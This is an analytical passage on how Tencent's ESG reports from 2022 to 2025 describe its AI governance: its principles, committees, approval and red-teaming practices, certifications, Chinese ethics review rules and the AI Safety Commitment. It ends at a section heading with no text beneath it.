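# AI Governance and Technology Ethics in Tencent's ESG Reports, 2022–2024

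## What Tencent's ESG reports are and who oversees them

Tencent Holdings is a Chinese internet company based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong since 2004. It runs the messaging app Weixin (WeChat outside mainland China) and sells games, advertising, payment services and cloud computing. Every April it publishes an environmental, social and governance (ESG) report on the previous year. ESG reports, read mainly by investors and regulators, cover aspects of a listed company's conduct that its financial accounts leave out, such as carbon emissions, working conditions, data privacy and the independence of the board. Artificial intelligence takes up a small part of Tencent's reports, with two of the 91 pages in the *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2022*.

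Much of the AI in question is Hunyuan, Tencent's family of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained once and then adapted to many products. Tencent launched Hunyuan in September 2023, but had already mentioned a model in development with strong Chinese-language abilities in its 2022 report, published that April. By the time of its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2024*, Tencent had released open-source versions that generate text, images, video and 3D objects.

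### What the Hong Kong exchange requires

The Hong Kong Stock Exchange's listing rules require Tencent, like every listed company, to publish an ESG report each year. An appendix to the rules sets out the contents. For 2022 and 2023 that appendix was the ESG Reporting Guide, which the exchange has since renamed the ESG Reporting Code. A few items are compulsory, including a statement from the board on how it oversees ESG matters. Most of the others are "comply or explain": the company reports on the item or gives a reason for leaving it out. For example, Tencent leaves out the two indicators on product recalls. In a note to the index of its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2023*, it classes them as "insignificant" because they have little to do with its main businesses.

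Neither the Guide nor the Code called for any disclosure on AI in these years, and the requirements added when the exchange turned its Guide into a Code concerned climate. The exchange therefore left Tencent to decide how much to write about AI governance. In the 2023 index, Tencent files its section on responsible AI under Aspect B6, "product responsibility", which covers health and safety, advertising, labelling and privacy. B6 has five numbered indicators, on recalls, complaints, intellectual property, quality assurance and consumer data protection. Tencent matches its privacy section to one of these and its intellectual property section to another, but matches the AI section to none. It indexed the AI pages of the 2022 report in the same way. The 2023 index also gives the AI section the user privacy and data security codes from the SASB standards, a voluntary set of industry-by-industry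 disclosures for investors.

### The Four Principles and "Tech for Good"

On 17 September 2018, Tencent's founder, Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), asked the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai whether AI will be "known, controlled, available and reliable", as reported in *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018). Jason Si, dean of Tencent's in-house think tank, then put these ideas into English as four principles: AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. He pronounces the initials, ARCC, as "ark". According to the Tencent Research Institute, Si had Noah's Ark in mind and thought that AI needed an "ethical ark". In May 2019, the World Economic Forum (2019) published an article proposing ARCC as a foundation for governing AI in China and elsewhere. Tencent's 2022 report cites this article for the Four Principles.

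"Available" has the broadest meaning of the four. The Tencent Research Institute uses it to mean that AI should reach as many people as possible, so that it does not create a new gap between people with and without access. The institute also uses the term to cover respect for human dignity, rights and cultural diversity, as well as "human-computer symbiosis". "Reliable" covers safety and security, meaning that a system should work as intended and withstand attack. "Comprehensible" means that people can understand how a system produces its output, and "controllable" means that humans stay in charge of it.

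These are aims, and nobody could judge that a product fails to meet them without further criteria, which the ESG reports do little to supply. In 2022 Tencent listed the four words with a footnote. In 2024 it dated the principles to 2018 and listed them as "Comprehensibility, Controllability, Availability, and Reliability", the order of Ma's original questions, again without defining them.

Tencent's corporate mission, "Value for Users, Tech for Good", sits above the principles. In his foreword to the 2022 report, Ma dates the mission to the "930 reform", a reorganisation that Tencent announced on 30 September 2018, about two weeks after the Shanghai speech. Tencent uses the slogan well beyond AI, including for research grants, charity platforms and hearing aids. Ma applied it to AI in his message for 2023, writing that before technical and business teams commit resources to a project, they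 must separate the work that Tencent is both able and willing to do from the work that it "can but will not do". This is closer to a working rule than the Four Principles are, but his message contains no example of a project that Tencent could have built and chose not to. Tencent also publishes a list of Responsible AI Principles on its website. The first, that AI should always serve humanity, refers to the same mission.

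### An investor's request

At least one investor group had asked Tencent to put AI ethics into its ESG report. EOS, the stewardship service of the asset manager Federated Hermes, presses companies on behalf of their shareholders. Federated Hermes' *Tencent case study* (2023) gives the chronology. In January 2019 EOS met Tencent and encouraged it to disclose how it considers business ethics, including AI ethics, in its next ESG report. That May, EOS sent Tencent a document of investor expectations on AI and data, and recommended that the company adopt its own principles for the ethical use of AI. This recommendation came eight months after Ma's speech, which suggests that EOS did not yet regard the four words as company policy. In May 2022 EOS added a set of digital rights principles, under which a company should disclose the range of purposes it uses algorithms for, explain how they work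 and let users decide whether to allow them.

The outcomes are mixed. Federated Hermes observes that Tencent's ESG reports have continued to describe an "evolving approach to AI and data privacy". It also points to a 2021 Tencent report on explainable AI, which it calls the first of its kind in China, two industry standards in Shenzhen (on cybersecurity for minors and on facial recognition), and an AI data security policy that applies the Four Principles. However, Tencent gave EOS only examples of ethical AI use, saying a full list would be burdensome. It also had not published regular figures on requests for user data from governments and third parties, which EOS had sought since 2020.

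The case study is good evidence that EOS made the request, but much weaker evidence that the request changed anything. Stewardship teams publish such studies to show clients that engagement works, and Tencent fact-checked this one. During the same years, Chinese lawmakers and regulators were writing rules on personal data and algorithms that would have pushed Tencent in a similar direction even without pressure from shareholders.

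### From the Board to the working group

Tencent's Board is formally responsible for ESG. At the end of 2024 it had eight directors: one executive, two non-executives from the Naspers group (a long-term shareholder) and five independents. The Board delegates ESG oversight to its Corporate Governance Committee, which consists of a non-executive chair and four independent members.

The ESG Working Group, which Tencent set up in 2021, sits below the committee. James Mitchell, the Chief Strategy Officer, and John Lo, the Chief Financial Officer, co-chair its Steering Team, which decides strategy and priorities. A Coordination Office acts as secretariat and reports to the Corporate Governance Committee. Employees from the business groups, whom Tencent calls ESG Champions, carry out the work and send updates to the office. The annual report goes up the same chain for review and for the Board's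 approval. For 2024, Tencent added a review by the Audit Committee.

The working group also has five special committees. They kept the same subjects in all three years:

- User privacy and data security. This committee works on better disclosure in its field and considers whether Tencent should join international initiatives.
- Diversity, equity and inclusion, where the task is to set a direction for the company and track progress.
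- Supply chain management, which brings ESG requirements into dealings with suppliers.
- Biodiversity conservation, including ways to measure the effect of conservation projects.
- Communications, which explains ESG to employees and seeks recognition outside the company.

Tencent's ESG structure included a committee for biodiversity throughout the period, but none for AI or technology ethics. The privacy committee is the closest, since AI products use personal data, but its remit does not cover how a model behaves. Tencent names an AI Technology Committee in its 2023 and 2024 reports but does not include it in its description of the ESG structure.

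The Board's Corporate Governance Committee reviews the whole ESG report, including the pages on AI. AI risks may also reach the Board through Tencent's risk review process, which takes in the company's main ESG risks. In that process, the Internal Control Department compiles a list of significant risks, which management and then the Audit Committee review. The only itemised account of what the directors reviewed does not mention AI. It covers 2022 and names five ESG subjects, though Tencent said the list was not complete: carbon neutrality, social value projects, diversity, the scope of the report, and new disclosure standards for sustainability and biodiversity.

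### How topics get in and what outsiders check

Tencent decides what to cover through a materiality assessment, a survey and ranking of ESG topics by importance. It hires an outside consultancy, which draws up a long list of topics from stakeholders' concerns, reporting standards and global trends, then seeks opinions on them. For 2024, Tencent collected more than 6,000 valid questionnaires from users, employees, suppliers, regulators, academics, journalists and others, and directors, managers and investors gave interviews. The assessment ends with a chart that plots the topics on two axes. In 2022 and 2023, the axes were impact on Tencent's business and impact on stakeholders; in 2024, the second became "social and environmental impact". Topics in the upper right corner matter most on both axes.

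None of the 27 topics on the 2022 list concerned AI. "Technological Ethics" appeared among 33 topics in 2023, and "AI Safety and Governance" among 30 in 2024. A high position on the chart can justify giving a topic more pages, but it does not show how well Tencent manages that topic, because questionnaire respondents rate the topic's importance, not the company's performance.

Outside checking could help in assessing performance. Each year Tencent hires the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to provide limited assurance, a light form of review. PwC asks questions, compares figures and tests some of them, then reports only whether it noticed anything to suggest that the checked information is wrong. Reasonable assurance requires much more testing and leads to a positive opinion, as in a financial audit. The exchange's rules do not require either kind of assurance.

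In the appendices to all three ESG reports, Tencent explains that PwC's engagement covers "selected ESG KPIs" (key performance indicators), not the whole report. In the Board statements for 2023 and 2024, Tencent says less specifically that the annual ESG report obtained limited assurance. Descriptions of committees and policies are not KPIs, so no auditor has assured Tencent's statement that it reviews its AI projects.

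The key performance tables in the appendices contain no AI figures in any of the three years. They cover the environment and employment, sometimes in detail. For 2024, Tencent reports using 95,428.2 litres of gasoline and losing 1,381 working days to injuries. It also had the testing company SGS verify its greenhouse gas emissions, about 6.06 million tonnes, to the stricter standard of reasonable assurance. The tables have no rows for the number of models Tencent tested for safety, projects reviewers turned down, or incidents its AI products caused.

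Elsewhere in the reports, the most prominent AI figures measure how widely Tencent uses the technology, and even these can't be compared from year to year. For 2023, Tencent reported over 600 product use cases for Hunyuan. A year later, it reported more than 700 use cases for AI in general.

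## The 2022 and 2023 reports: from data rules to an AI Technology Committee

In its 2022 report, Tencent treated AI governance mainly as a question of handling data. By the 2023 report, Hunyuan was on the market, and Tencent described a coordinating committee, an approval procedure for new products, and attacks it staged on its own model. Each report also has a page on Tencent's uses of AI, which leaves about one page on governance in 2022 and two in 2023.

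### Data rules in the 2022 report

The AI section of the 2022 report begins with the business case. Tencent expected AI to be a "growth multiplier" and planned to use its own foundation models behind the scenes while adding AI features across its products. The section then lists the Four Principles. Tencent reasoned that the people who create AI products need to understand technology ethics, so during 2022 it developed an internal course on technology ethics and AI governance and trained technical staff regularly.

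Tencent did not report how many people took the ethics course, what it taught or whether it was compulsory. The Chinese edition of the 2023 report does give attendance figures for specialist courses in information security, with 11,138 attendances and more than 23,611 hours (Tencent, 2024). The AI section for 2023 does not mention the ethics course, so readers cannot tell whether it continued.

The AI Data Security Management Policy was more concrete. A taskforce on personal information and data compliance guided the work, and according to Tencent the policy binds every business unit at every stage of handling AI data. Its main requirements are:

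- Data minimisation. Teams may use only the types and quantity of data they need, for a clear and reasonable purpose.
- Legal compliance, which rules out illegal trading or disclosure of personal data and obliges teams to guard against theft.
- Graded protection. Tencent sorts AI data by importance and gives priority to protecting sensitive data.
- Minimum access, meaning that staff get the narrowest permissions their work allows and must keep the data they use traceable.
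- A set process for destroying data, along with regular security assessments by the people who use it.

Most of this is ordinary data protection applied to AI. A team building a speech recogniser, for example, would have to justify the recordings it asked for, restrict who could open them and eventually delete them. These rules reduce the risk of leaks and misuse of personal data, but they do little to control how a finished model behaves, since a model trained entirely on lawful, well-guarded data can still give biased or dangerous answers.

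Data minimisation is also hard to apply to foundation models, because they generally improve with more data. Tencent acknowledged in its next report that progress in AI relies on "vast amounts of data", but it has not explained how a team training Hunyuan should decide what the minimum is.

The second AI page in the 2022 report lists projects that Tencent considers socially useful: hearing-aid software that makes speech up to 85% clearer in noisy settings, a search of telescope data that found 22 pulsars in a year, factory inspection up to ten times as efficient as before, and several medical tools. Tencent presents them as results of "responsible AI practices", and they are good evidence that it puts AI to worthwhile uses. However, Tencent describes no controls on this page and does not explain how it checked the projects for risk, even for a surgical navigation system that had been through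 more than 30 clinical trials.

The emphasis on data matches Tencent's materiality assessment for that year, which had no AI topic but classed "User Privacy and Cyber Security" as highly material.

### A committee organised by technology

The AI Technology Committee first appears in the 2023 report. According to Tencent, it coordinates AI work across the company, helps teams collaborate, "reviews and sets directions for AI projects", and ensures that AI systems are fair, transparent, private and secure. The wording in the Chinese edition is slightly weaker. There, the committee gives projects 评估和指导 ("assessment and guidance"), and a project team could in principle decline to follow guidance.

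The committee has working groups on natural language processing, optical character recognition, image recognition, recommendation algorithms, the training and running of deep learning models, and large language models. Tencent notes that the list is incomplete. Each group it names covers a technology rather than a risk such as bias, misuse or loss of control. This may work, since specialists in image recognition are likely to know how image recognition fails. But it also suggests that the committee is at least as much a place for engineers to discuss their work as a way to oversee it.

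The groups must follow Tencent's "AI governance principles and practices". The AI section of the 2023 report does not identify these principles or mention the Four Principles that Tencent listed a year earlier.

Tencent does not name the committee's members or say whom it reports to, how often it meets or whether it can stop a release. The committee's influence depends on these details. For example, if a working group discovered a week before launch that a model regularly gave discriminatory answers, the 2023 description does not make clear whether the committee could block the launch or only advise the product team to fix the problem. Tencent changed the description in its 2024 report.

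### Approval, attack tests and filtering

A second new control, which deals directly with launches, is an internal system for evaluating and approving new products and features that generate content with AI. Tencent also names an "AI Data Security Management System", but these rules already appeared in the 2022 report. Their Chinese title, 腾讯AI数据安全管理制度, is the same in both years, and the translators rendered 制度 as "policy" in 2022 and "system" in 2023. Tencent did add requirements for AI data to some of its other data security standards in 2023.

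The approval system may be the strongest control in either report, because it implies that a new generative AI product or feature needs permission before launch. But Tencent gives only the system's title, without saying who evaluates products, what criteria they use, or how many products have failed. The Chinese title contains 报批, "to submit for approval", which does not indicate whether the approver is a manager or a regulator. Tencent is more definite about privacy. In the executive summary, it calls privacy impact assessments "a compulsory step" in developing and operating products.

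In his message for 2023, Ma says that before a project receives any resources, teams must separate out what Tencent "can but will not do". He leaves that judgement to the technical and business teams and does not mention the AI Technology Committee.

Tencent also described how it tests Hunyuan's defences, a practice often called red-teaming. Its staff follow new attack techniques in industry and academic research, reproduce them and try them on the model to find and reduce weaknesses before release. This is a sensible method because outsiders will try the same attacks anyway. However, Tencent does not report any results, including how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded and which weaknesses it fixed. It also does not say how safe the model had to be before release or mention any outside testers.

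Tencent devotes one sentence to output filtering. It says built-in filters improve the quality of its models' output, but does not specify what the filters remove. Elsewhere in the AI section, it lists research on detecting subtly toxic content, on attacks that extract private training data from a model, and on building social ethics into models. It says it has begun to develop and apply security measures in these areas.

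In the English edition, Tencent also says it conducts security and compliance assessments "for AI products and services", apparently all of them. The Chinese edition limits these assessments to projects involving international (国际) AI products and services. The difference matters because most of Tencent's users are in mainland China. Domestic products may still be assessed through the approval system, but the English sentence on its own overstates what Tencent told its Chinese readers.

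### Content security, outside the AI section

Some of the controls that affect AI products appear on the following page, under digital safety and well-being. Tencent says a Decision Committee manages content security across its products, and that in 2023 the committee strengthened its work on AI and on important new products and functions. "Content security" here means keeping out harmful material, such as violence, extremism, hate, false information, self-harm and pornography.

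Products in the approval system may well go to the Decision Committee. Tencent's descriptions of the system and the committee both refer to new products and new functions, in nearly the same Chinese words. The committee also coordinates content security for the whole company, so it would be a natural body to clear a chatbot. Tencent does not say that the two are connected, and it does not explain how the Decision Committee and the AI Technology Committee divide their work.

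Tencent's algorithm security and compliance team also carries out regular self-assessments of product algorithms, mainly the recommendation algorithms that choose which videos, articles and advertisements people see. The team checks whether the company's measures to protect users' rights and control harmful content are working, but the report gives none of its findings. Recommendation algorithms reach far more people than Hunyuan did in 2023, so these assessments are an important part of Tencent's AI governance even though the report describes them outside its AI section.

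Tencent relies on platform rules to govern material that users make with AI. Creators on Weixin's short-video service must label unreal content that they generate or synthesise with AI, and must not use it for improper marketing. Tencent promises strict penalties but does not report how many it has imposed. It does report enforcement figures for counterfeit goods. In 2023, the same video service dealt with more than 76,000 live streams selling fakes and penalised over 25,000 sellers.

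Tencent had added "Technological Ethics" to its list of material topics by then, but the 2023 report has no section of that name. The report covers the topic in its AI section and in its discussion of these content controls.

### What the certificates can show

Tencent ends the AI section of its 2023 report with a list of four achievements: two outside assessments of Hunyuan, a testing tool it helped to build, and a research report on the security and ethics of large models, which it released in January 2024.

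The first assessment came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. On 1 September 2023 the academy gave Hunyuan a "Trustworthy AI Assessment Certificate" for meeting standards in three modules: basic service platform, model development and model capability. The module names suggest that the assessment tested whether the model and the system around it work properly. Tencent does not say whether it also tested safety.

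The second assessment was China's official standards compliance test for large models. Hunyuan was among the first models to pass, on 22 December 2023, at a meeting of the AI sub-committee of the national committee for information technology standards. Tencent says the model performed exceptionally well in generality, intelligence and security. It describes the test on two consecutive pages under slightly different English names, so someone reading quickly could think Hunyuan passed two tests.

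For both assessments, Tencent gives the date and outcome but no scores, pass marks or sample questions, and it does not direct readers to published results. A pass shows that the tested version of Hunyuan met a standard at the time, but it is unknown how demanding the standard was, how narrowly the model passed or whether later versions would pass. Tencent also calls itself a "key member" of the national standards committee whose sub-committee announced the December result, so the assessment was closer to the company than the word "official" implies. However, companies commonly sit on standards bodies, which need their expertise, and nothing suggests that Tencent assessed its own model.

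The testing tool, dated 24 November 2023, is a security benchmark for large language models. Tencent's Hunyuan team and its Zhuque Lab built it with Tsinghua University and OWASP China, the Chinese branch of an open community that works on software security. The benchmark covers prompt security, roughly whether a hostile user can manipulate the model through what they type, and content security, which concerns harmful output. Both address the dangers of a public chatbot much more closely than the modules in the September certificate do. Tencent does not report how Hunyuan scored.

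Tencent already pays for stronger checks on its cloud business. Every six months, an outside accounting firm audits Tencent Cloud's security controls, examining whether they are well designed and whether they work in practice. Tencent says it provides the reports to customers, regulators, shareholders and others. A similar audit of the AI approval system could establish whether products actually go through it, which no test of the model can do.

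### Whether Tencent has a technology ethics committee

Neither report documents a technology ethics committee (科技伦理委员会) at Tencent, meaning a body that reviews research and products for ethical risk. The Chinese text shows that this is not an omission in translation. The Chinese AI section for 2022 uses the term 科技伦理 ("technology ethics") only for staff training, and the equivalent section for 2023 names only one committee, the AI Technology Committee (AI技术委员会). The Responsible AI Principles on Tencent's website mention "safety red lines" and "robust internal governance" but no committee. Tencent may still have an ethics committee that these sources do not name.

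Chinese rules now require some AI companies to have an ethics committee. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), issued by ten government, academic and military bodies, took effect on 1 December 2023. China already had a law and high-level policy on technology ethics, but these gave organisations little that they could apply directly, as 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* ("Companies may need to set up their own ethics committees").

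The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) covers research on people, including work that uses personal data, research on animals, and other research that could create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Article 4 makes each company responsible for its own reviews. An organisation working in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics review committee if its research touches "ethically sensitive" areas, and must give the committee staff, offices and funding. Other organisations may set one up if they need it.

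A patent attorney's notes on a machine translation, published by Mondaq (2023), give the voting rules. A committee needs at least seven members, of whom at least five must attend a meeting. Two-thirds of those present must agree, so a project needs at least four votes. *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023), published in China Daily, reports that the measures add a second review for activities with relatively high ethical risks.

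Whether Article 4 obliges Tencent to have a committee depends on whether its work counts as ethically sensitive, and there is a strong case that some of it does. Besides Hunyuan, Tencent develops AI to help diagnose glaucoma and cervical cancer, and in 2023 it released a language model for medicine. Hospitals that take part in such projects may review them through their own committees, but those reviews would not cover work Tencent does alone.

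The AI Technology Committee might be conducting ethics reviews under another name, since it reviews projects and its remit includes fairness, but it would be an odd fit. Under Article 3, ethics reviews should be independent, and this committee also sets the direction of the projects it reviews. Reviewers should also publish their rules and procedures, with allowances for commercial and state secrets, and Tencent has published neither for this committee.

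None of this proves a breach. The measures had been in force for only a month when the 2023 reporting year ended, and the Hong Kong exchange does not ask companies to list their ethics committees. But Tencent had time to prepare. The ministry published a draft in April 2023, when 顾, 尤 and 郑 (2023) observed in *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》* that many AI companies were already setting up ethics committees voluntarily. A company that had done so would have had an obvious reason to mention its committee in an ESG report.

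China has since added rules specifically for AI. On 3 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). An earlier draft, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, applied to technology companies, universities and others that create AI algorithms, models or systems. It required them either to set up an ethics review committee or to outsource the work to one. Under the draft, Tencent could comply without its own committee if it outsourced the review of its models.

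## The 2024 report and what followed it

Tencent gave AI three pages in its 2024 report, under the new title "AI Safety Governance", and set out its controls as a framework for the first time. It had also signed an outside pledge, the AI Safety Commitment, so readers could compare the report with its commitments. In its 2025 report, published in April 2026, Tencent added five principles and a fuller account of who reviews its AI products.

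### Data, algorithms and operations

Tencent divides its controls into three parts, which roughly follow a model from training to use:

- Data. Tencent sets security policies for the whole life of AI data, assigns responsibilities to departments and vets its sources for reliability. It then cleans the data and filters out unsafe material.
- Algorithms. Staff keep testing and adjusting models, fix weaknesses, strengthen resistance to attack and try to reduce bias. Security teams from several departments also review the models.
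- Operations, where several layers of protection are meant to keep a model's output safe and accurate. Tencent also uses "content identification technologies" to track risky material.

The data rules largely continue the 2022 policy. The algorithm controls fill the main gap in that policy because they cover how a finished model behaves. The operational controls are harder to interpret. The Chinese edition calls the tracking method 内容标识技术, and 标识 is also the usual Chinese word for the labels that mark AI-generated content. Tencent may mean labels or watermarks rather than software that detects harmful material.

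The framework has no thresholds. For example, it does not specify how much lower a hiring tool would have to score older applicants before Tencent delayed the product.

Tencent also promises users of its AI products a way to complain and a reply within the legal time limit, "if any". Elsewhere in the report, it says its consumer internet business received 153,962,802 complaints in 2024, but it does not say how many concerned AI.

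Tencent also writes in the section that its AI business and products "focus on innovation and application in civilian sectors". This describes where most of the work goes but does not rule out military customers, and Tencent names no policy that would. The sentence does not appear in the AI section for 2025.

### Tests, training and certificates

The largest safety exercise in the 2024 report is a set of security assessments "involving over 1,000 employees", which covered harmful content, privacy and the security of the models. In the Chinese edition, Tencent adds that its AI security team launched large-scale tests several times (多次), with more than a thousand people in each. This is a substantial effort, and a large, varied group of testers should find problems that a small specialist team would miss. But Tencent does not report which models they tested, what they found or whether any product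 changed as a result.

Tencent also provided AI safety assessments and training for its business teams so that their models would comply with laws and standards. The report gives no attendance figure for the training, as with the 2022 ethics course.

In the executive summary, Tencent states that it had no cybersecurity or data-breach incidents during the year, which is the closest the report comes to giving a safety outcome. The statement directly follows a sentence about AI safety governance, but it covers a narrower set of failures, which would not include a chatbot giving a user dangerous medical advice.

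Tencent lists several certificates and standards for 2024:

- In April it helped to write two standards on testing the security of generative AI applications and large language models. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) issued both.
- In May, Hunyuan passed a security verification by the China Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection Centre, with praise for its design and development security.
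- In December, WDTA and the Cloud Security Alliance Greater China gave Tencent a qualification in "AI Security, Trustworthiness and Responsibility".
- Tencent was also helping to develop a local standard in Shenzhen on value alignment, meaning methods for keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values.

As with the 2023 certificates, Tencent publishes no scores. WDTA also gave Tencent the December qualification only eight months after publishing standards that Tencent had helped to draft.

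Another achievement Tencent claims is mostly legal compliance. In the English edition, Tencent describes Hunyuan as among the first foundation models to meet Chinese requirements on synthetic content, service management and recommendation algorithms. The Chinese edition adds that Hunyuan did so by completing 备案, a filing with the authorities. In its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("AI Safety Governance Research Report", 2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which certified Hunyuan in 2023, treats this filing as a routine step before launch.

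Tencent reports nearly 14,000 stars (users' bookmarks) for its open Hunyuan models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and argues that open models cut costs for small companies and individual developers. But once someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, Tencent can no longer filter its output or monitor its use, and the framework does not address this problem. The academy similarly warns that simple safeguards added at the service end are hard to apply to open models. Because Tencent cannot easily withdraw these models, it could test them more strictly before release, but it describes no separate procedure for them.

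### The AI Safety Commitment

In December 2024 Tencent signed a voluntary pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which the academy drafted through the alliance. The pledge lists 17 first signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The Tencent company that signed was Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems, not the listed parent company.

In its 2024 report, Tencent summarises the pledge as covering security teams, safety assessments, data security and transparency. The summary leaves out two of the six commitments, the ones on infrastructure and frontier research. The table compares all six with what Tencent reported for the year.

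| Commitment | What signatories promise | What Tencent reported for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams and risk management | Name a leader for AI safety, set up specialist teams, define "risk baselines", take suitable precautions with open-source models and manage risk throughout development and use | An AI security team and risk assessment at every stage; no named leader, baselines or open-source precautions |
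| II. Model testing | Have specialists attack models before each release or update; test large models for reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Attack tests and the exercises with over 1,000 people; no results |
| III. Data security | Detect and deal with poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, control access and stop models from revealing secrets | Vetting, cleaning and anonymisation of data; no mention of poisoning in the AI section |
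| IV. Infrastructure security | Monitor the hardware and software that AI runs on, carry out regular penetration tests and prepare for incidents | Yearly security tests and round-the-clock incident response for its information systems in general |
| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries | The safety measures in the ESG report; no account of Hunyuan's limitations in the AI section |
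| VI. Frontier research | Study bias, discrimination and loss of control in new uses such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings | Research on reliable models and a published study of large-model security and ethics; nothing on agents in the AI section |

Tencent's reporting matches the pledge most closely on data and on whether teams and tests exist. It is weakest on commitments to disclose things an outsider could check, such as a risk baseline or a model's known limitations. A gap in the table does not show that Tencent broke a promise, because it signed the pledge in the last month of the reporting year and may meet some commitments through documents other than its ESG report.

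Commitment V requires signatories to disclose their safety measures, but the alliance sets no deadline, format or minimum content for these disclosures. It has no audits or penalties. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", which in practice leaves checking to anyone who chooses to do it.

In July 2025, the alliance organised a round of disclosure in which 18 companies described their practices under the six commitments, and it put 43 items on a public website, according to the academy. These included team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans, which is more specific than anything in Tencent's 2024 report. The academy does not name the companies. Tencent probably took part, since its 2025 report has a photograph captioned as "industry sharing" on its safety commitments, but the caption doesn't establish that Tencent filed a disclosure. The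 published items are the companies' own accounts, and the academy treats testing that could check whether they are true as future work.

Also in July 2025, a Chinese research network that includes the academy issued a revised pledge with seven commitments. The Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) reposted the full text. The seventh commitment concerns international cooperation. The sixth now covers the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but it no longer includes a promise to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. In that respect, the revision commits companies to less than the pledge Tencent signed. DeepSeek, a signatory in 2024, was absent from the new round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The AI section of Tencent's 2025 report mentions only the original pledge.

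In July 2026, the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. Tencent was among the first 31 signatories, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Like Tencent's 2022 policy, the pact covers personal data but not how the system behaves.

### Did the AI Technology Committee lose authority?

Someone comparing the English reports for 2023 and 2024 could conclude that Tencent had weakened its AI Technology Committee. According to the 2023 report, the committee "reviews and sets directions for AI projects" and ensures that AI systems are fair, transparent, private and secure. According to the 2024 report, it exists to promote exchanges between teams and to "evaluate and guide" projects, while technical teams under it handle ethical questions, development principles and performance evaluation.

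Most of the apparent loss of authority over projects comes from translation. The Chinese wording is the same in both years, but Tencent translated it more strongly in 2023.

Neither language edition of the 2024 report makes the committee responsible for ensuring fairness, transparency, privacy or security. This is probably a more accurate description, since a committee that guides projects cannot guarantee how the finished systems behave. But it also means Tencent no longer names anyone as responsible for those four results. Nothing in either edition indicates that the committee's work changed.

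Tencent also tasks the committee with promoting AI development within the company. This role is in tension with evaluating AI projects, because it gives the committee a reason to approve them.

Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* answers some of the questions left open in 2023. The committee, now called the "AI Technical Committee" in English, is a sub-committee of a company-wide Technical Committee and is made up of the business groups' AI technical leads. Its working groups include one on AI evaluation and one on trustworthy AI, whereas all the groups Tencent named in 2023 covered technologies. Tencent writes that the committee provides "security assessments and governance" for AI projects. This sounds stronger than "evaluate and guide", though the earlier translations are a reason not to read much into the difference.

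The membership makes the committee well informed but not independent. Technical leads are also responsible for releasing products, and Tencent mentions no members from outside the business groups. Tencent still does not say whether the committee can block a release, and it names no technology ethics committee in the AI section.

### Five principles and undefined red lines

In the executive summary for 2025, Tencent writes that it "formalised" its commitment to Responsible AI principles. There are five:

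1. AI should always serve humanity, in line with "Tech for Good".
2. Tencent keeps improving its management of AI risks, including privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and misuse.
3. It identifies and responds to risks during development, deployment and operation, partly by setting "safety red lines".
4. It tells users what its AI can and cannot do.
5. It works with others in the industry on standards and responsible development.

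The 2025 AI section omits the Four Principles, which Tencent had cited a year earlier. Parts of the new principles are easier to check. For example, anyone can open a Tencent chatbot and see whether it explains its limitations, as the fourth principle requires. However, several read more like descriptions of what Tencent already does than rules that could stop it from doing something.

The red lines in the third principle could be such rules. A red line normally marks something a company will not do whatever the commercial benefit, such as releasing a model that gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. But Tencent does not define its red lines in the 2025 report or on its principles page. It gives no examples and does not say who sets them or what happens when a model crosses one.

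Tencent is much more open about its red lines for staff conduct than about those for AI. Its staff code of conduct defines prohibited behaviour, such as fraud and bribery, and the penalties for it. In 2025 its anti-fraud department, which reports to the Audit Committee, investigated over 70 cases of "Red Line violations", and Tencent dismissed more than 90 people. A comparable account for AI would list the red lines and state how many models had crossed them.

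### Reviews and certification in the 2025 report

The most useful addition for 2025 is a description of how Tencent reviews AI products. Before launch, several departments jointly assess a model's safety and its compliance with regulations. Tencent says technical, security, operational and legal staff take part in its cross-departmental reviews of algorithms, and the same departments probably review launches. After launch, it combines automated monitoring with manual sampling to track accuracy, stability, fairness and inappropriate content. User reports go back to the technical teams. This is much more detail than in 2023, when Tencent gave only the name of an approval system, but the only release standard it mentions is compliance with regulations.

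Tencent also describes more technical defences, partly because AI systems now use other software. One tool scans models for vulnerabilities and checks for risks in the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for connecting models to outside data and tools. A security gateway blocks threats to running systems, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Tencent again does not report success rates for these defences or for its red-teaming.

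Tencent Cloud obtained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers how an organisation identifies, assesses and responds to AI risks, assigns responsibility and improves its procedures. Certification means that an auditor found a system for doing this in place, not that any particular model is safe, so two companies with very different safety thresholds could both pass. The academy observes that developers find the standard's abstract requirements hard to put into practice. Tencent does not say in the AI section whether Tencent Cloud's certification extends to the teams that train Hunyuan or build AI features for Weixin.

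Tencent's one new company-wide oversight body for 2025, the Personal Information Protection Committee, deals with privacy. The ESG Working Group still has five special committees, none of them for AI. In the Board statement, Tencent again gives a partial list of the matters the Corporate Governance Committee tracks, and AI is still not on it.

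## How the reports compare with Western developers' disclosures

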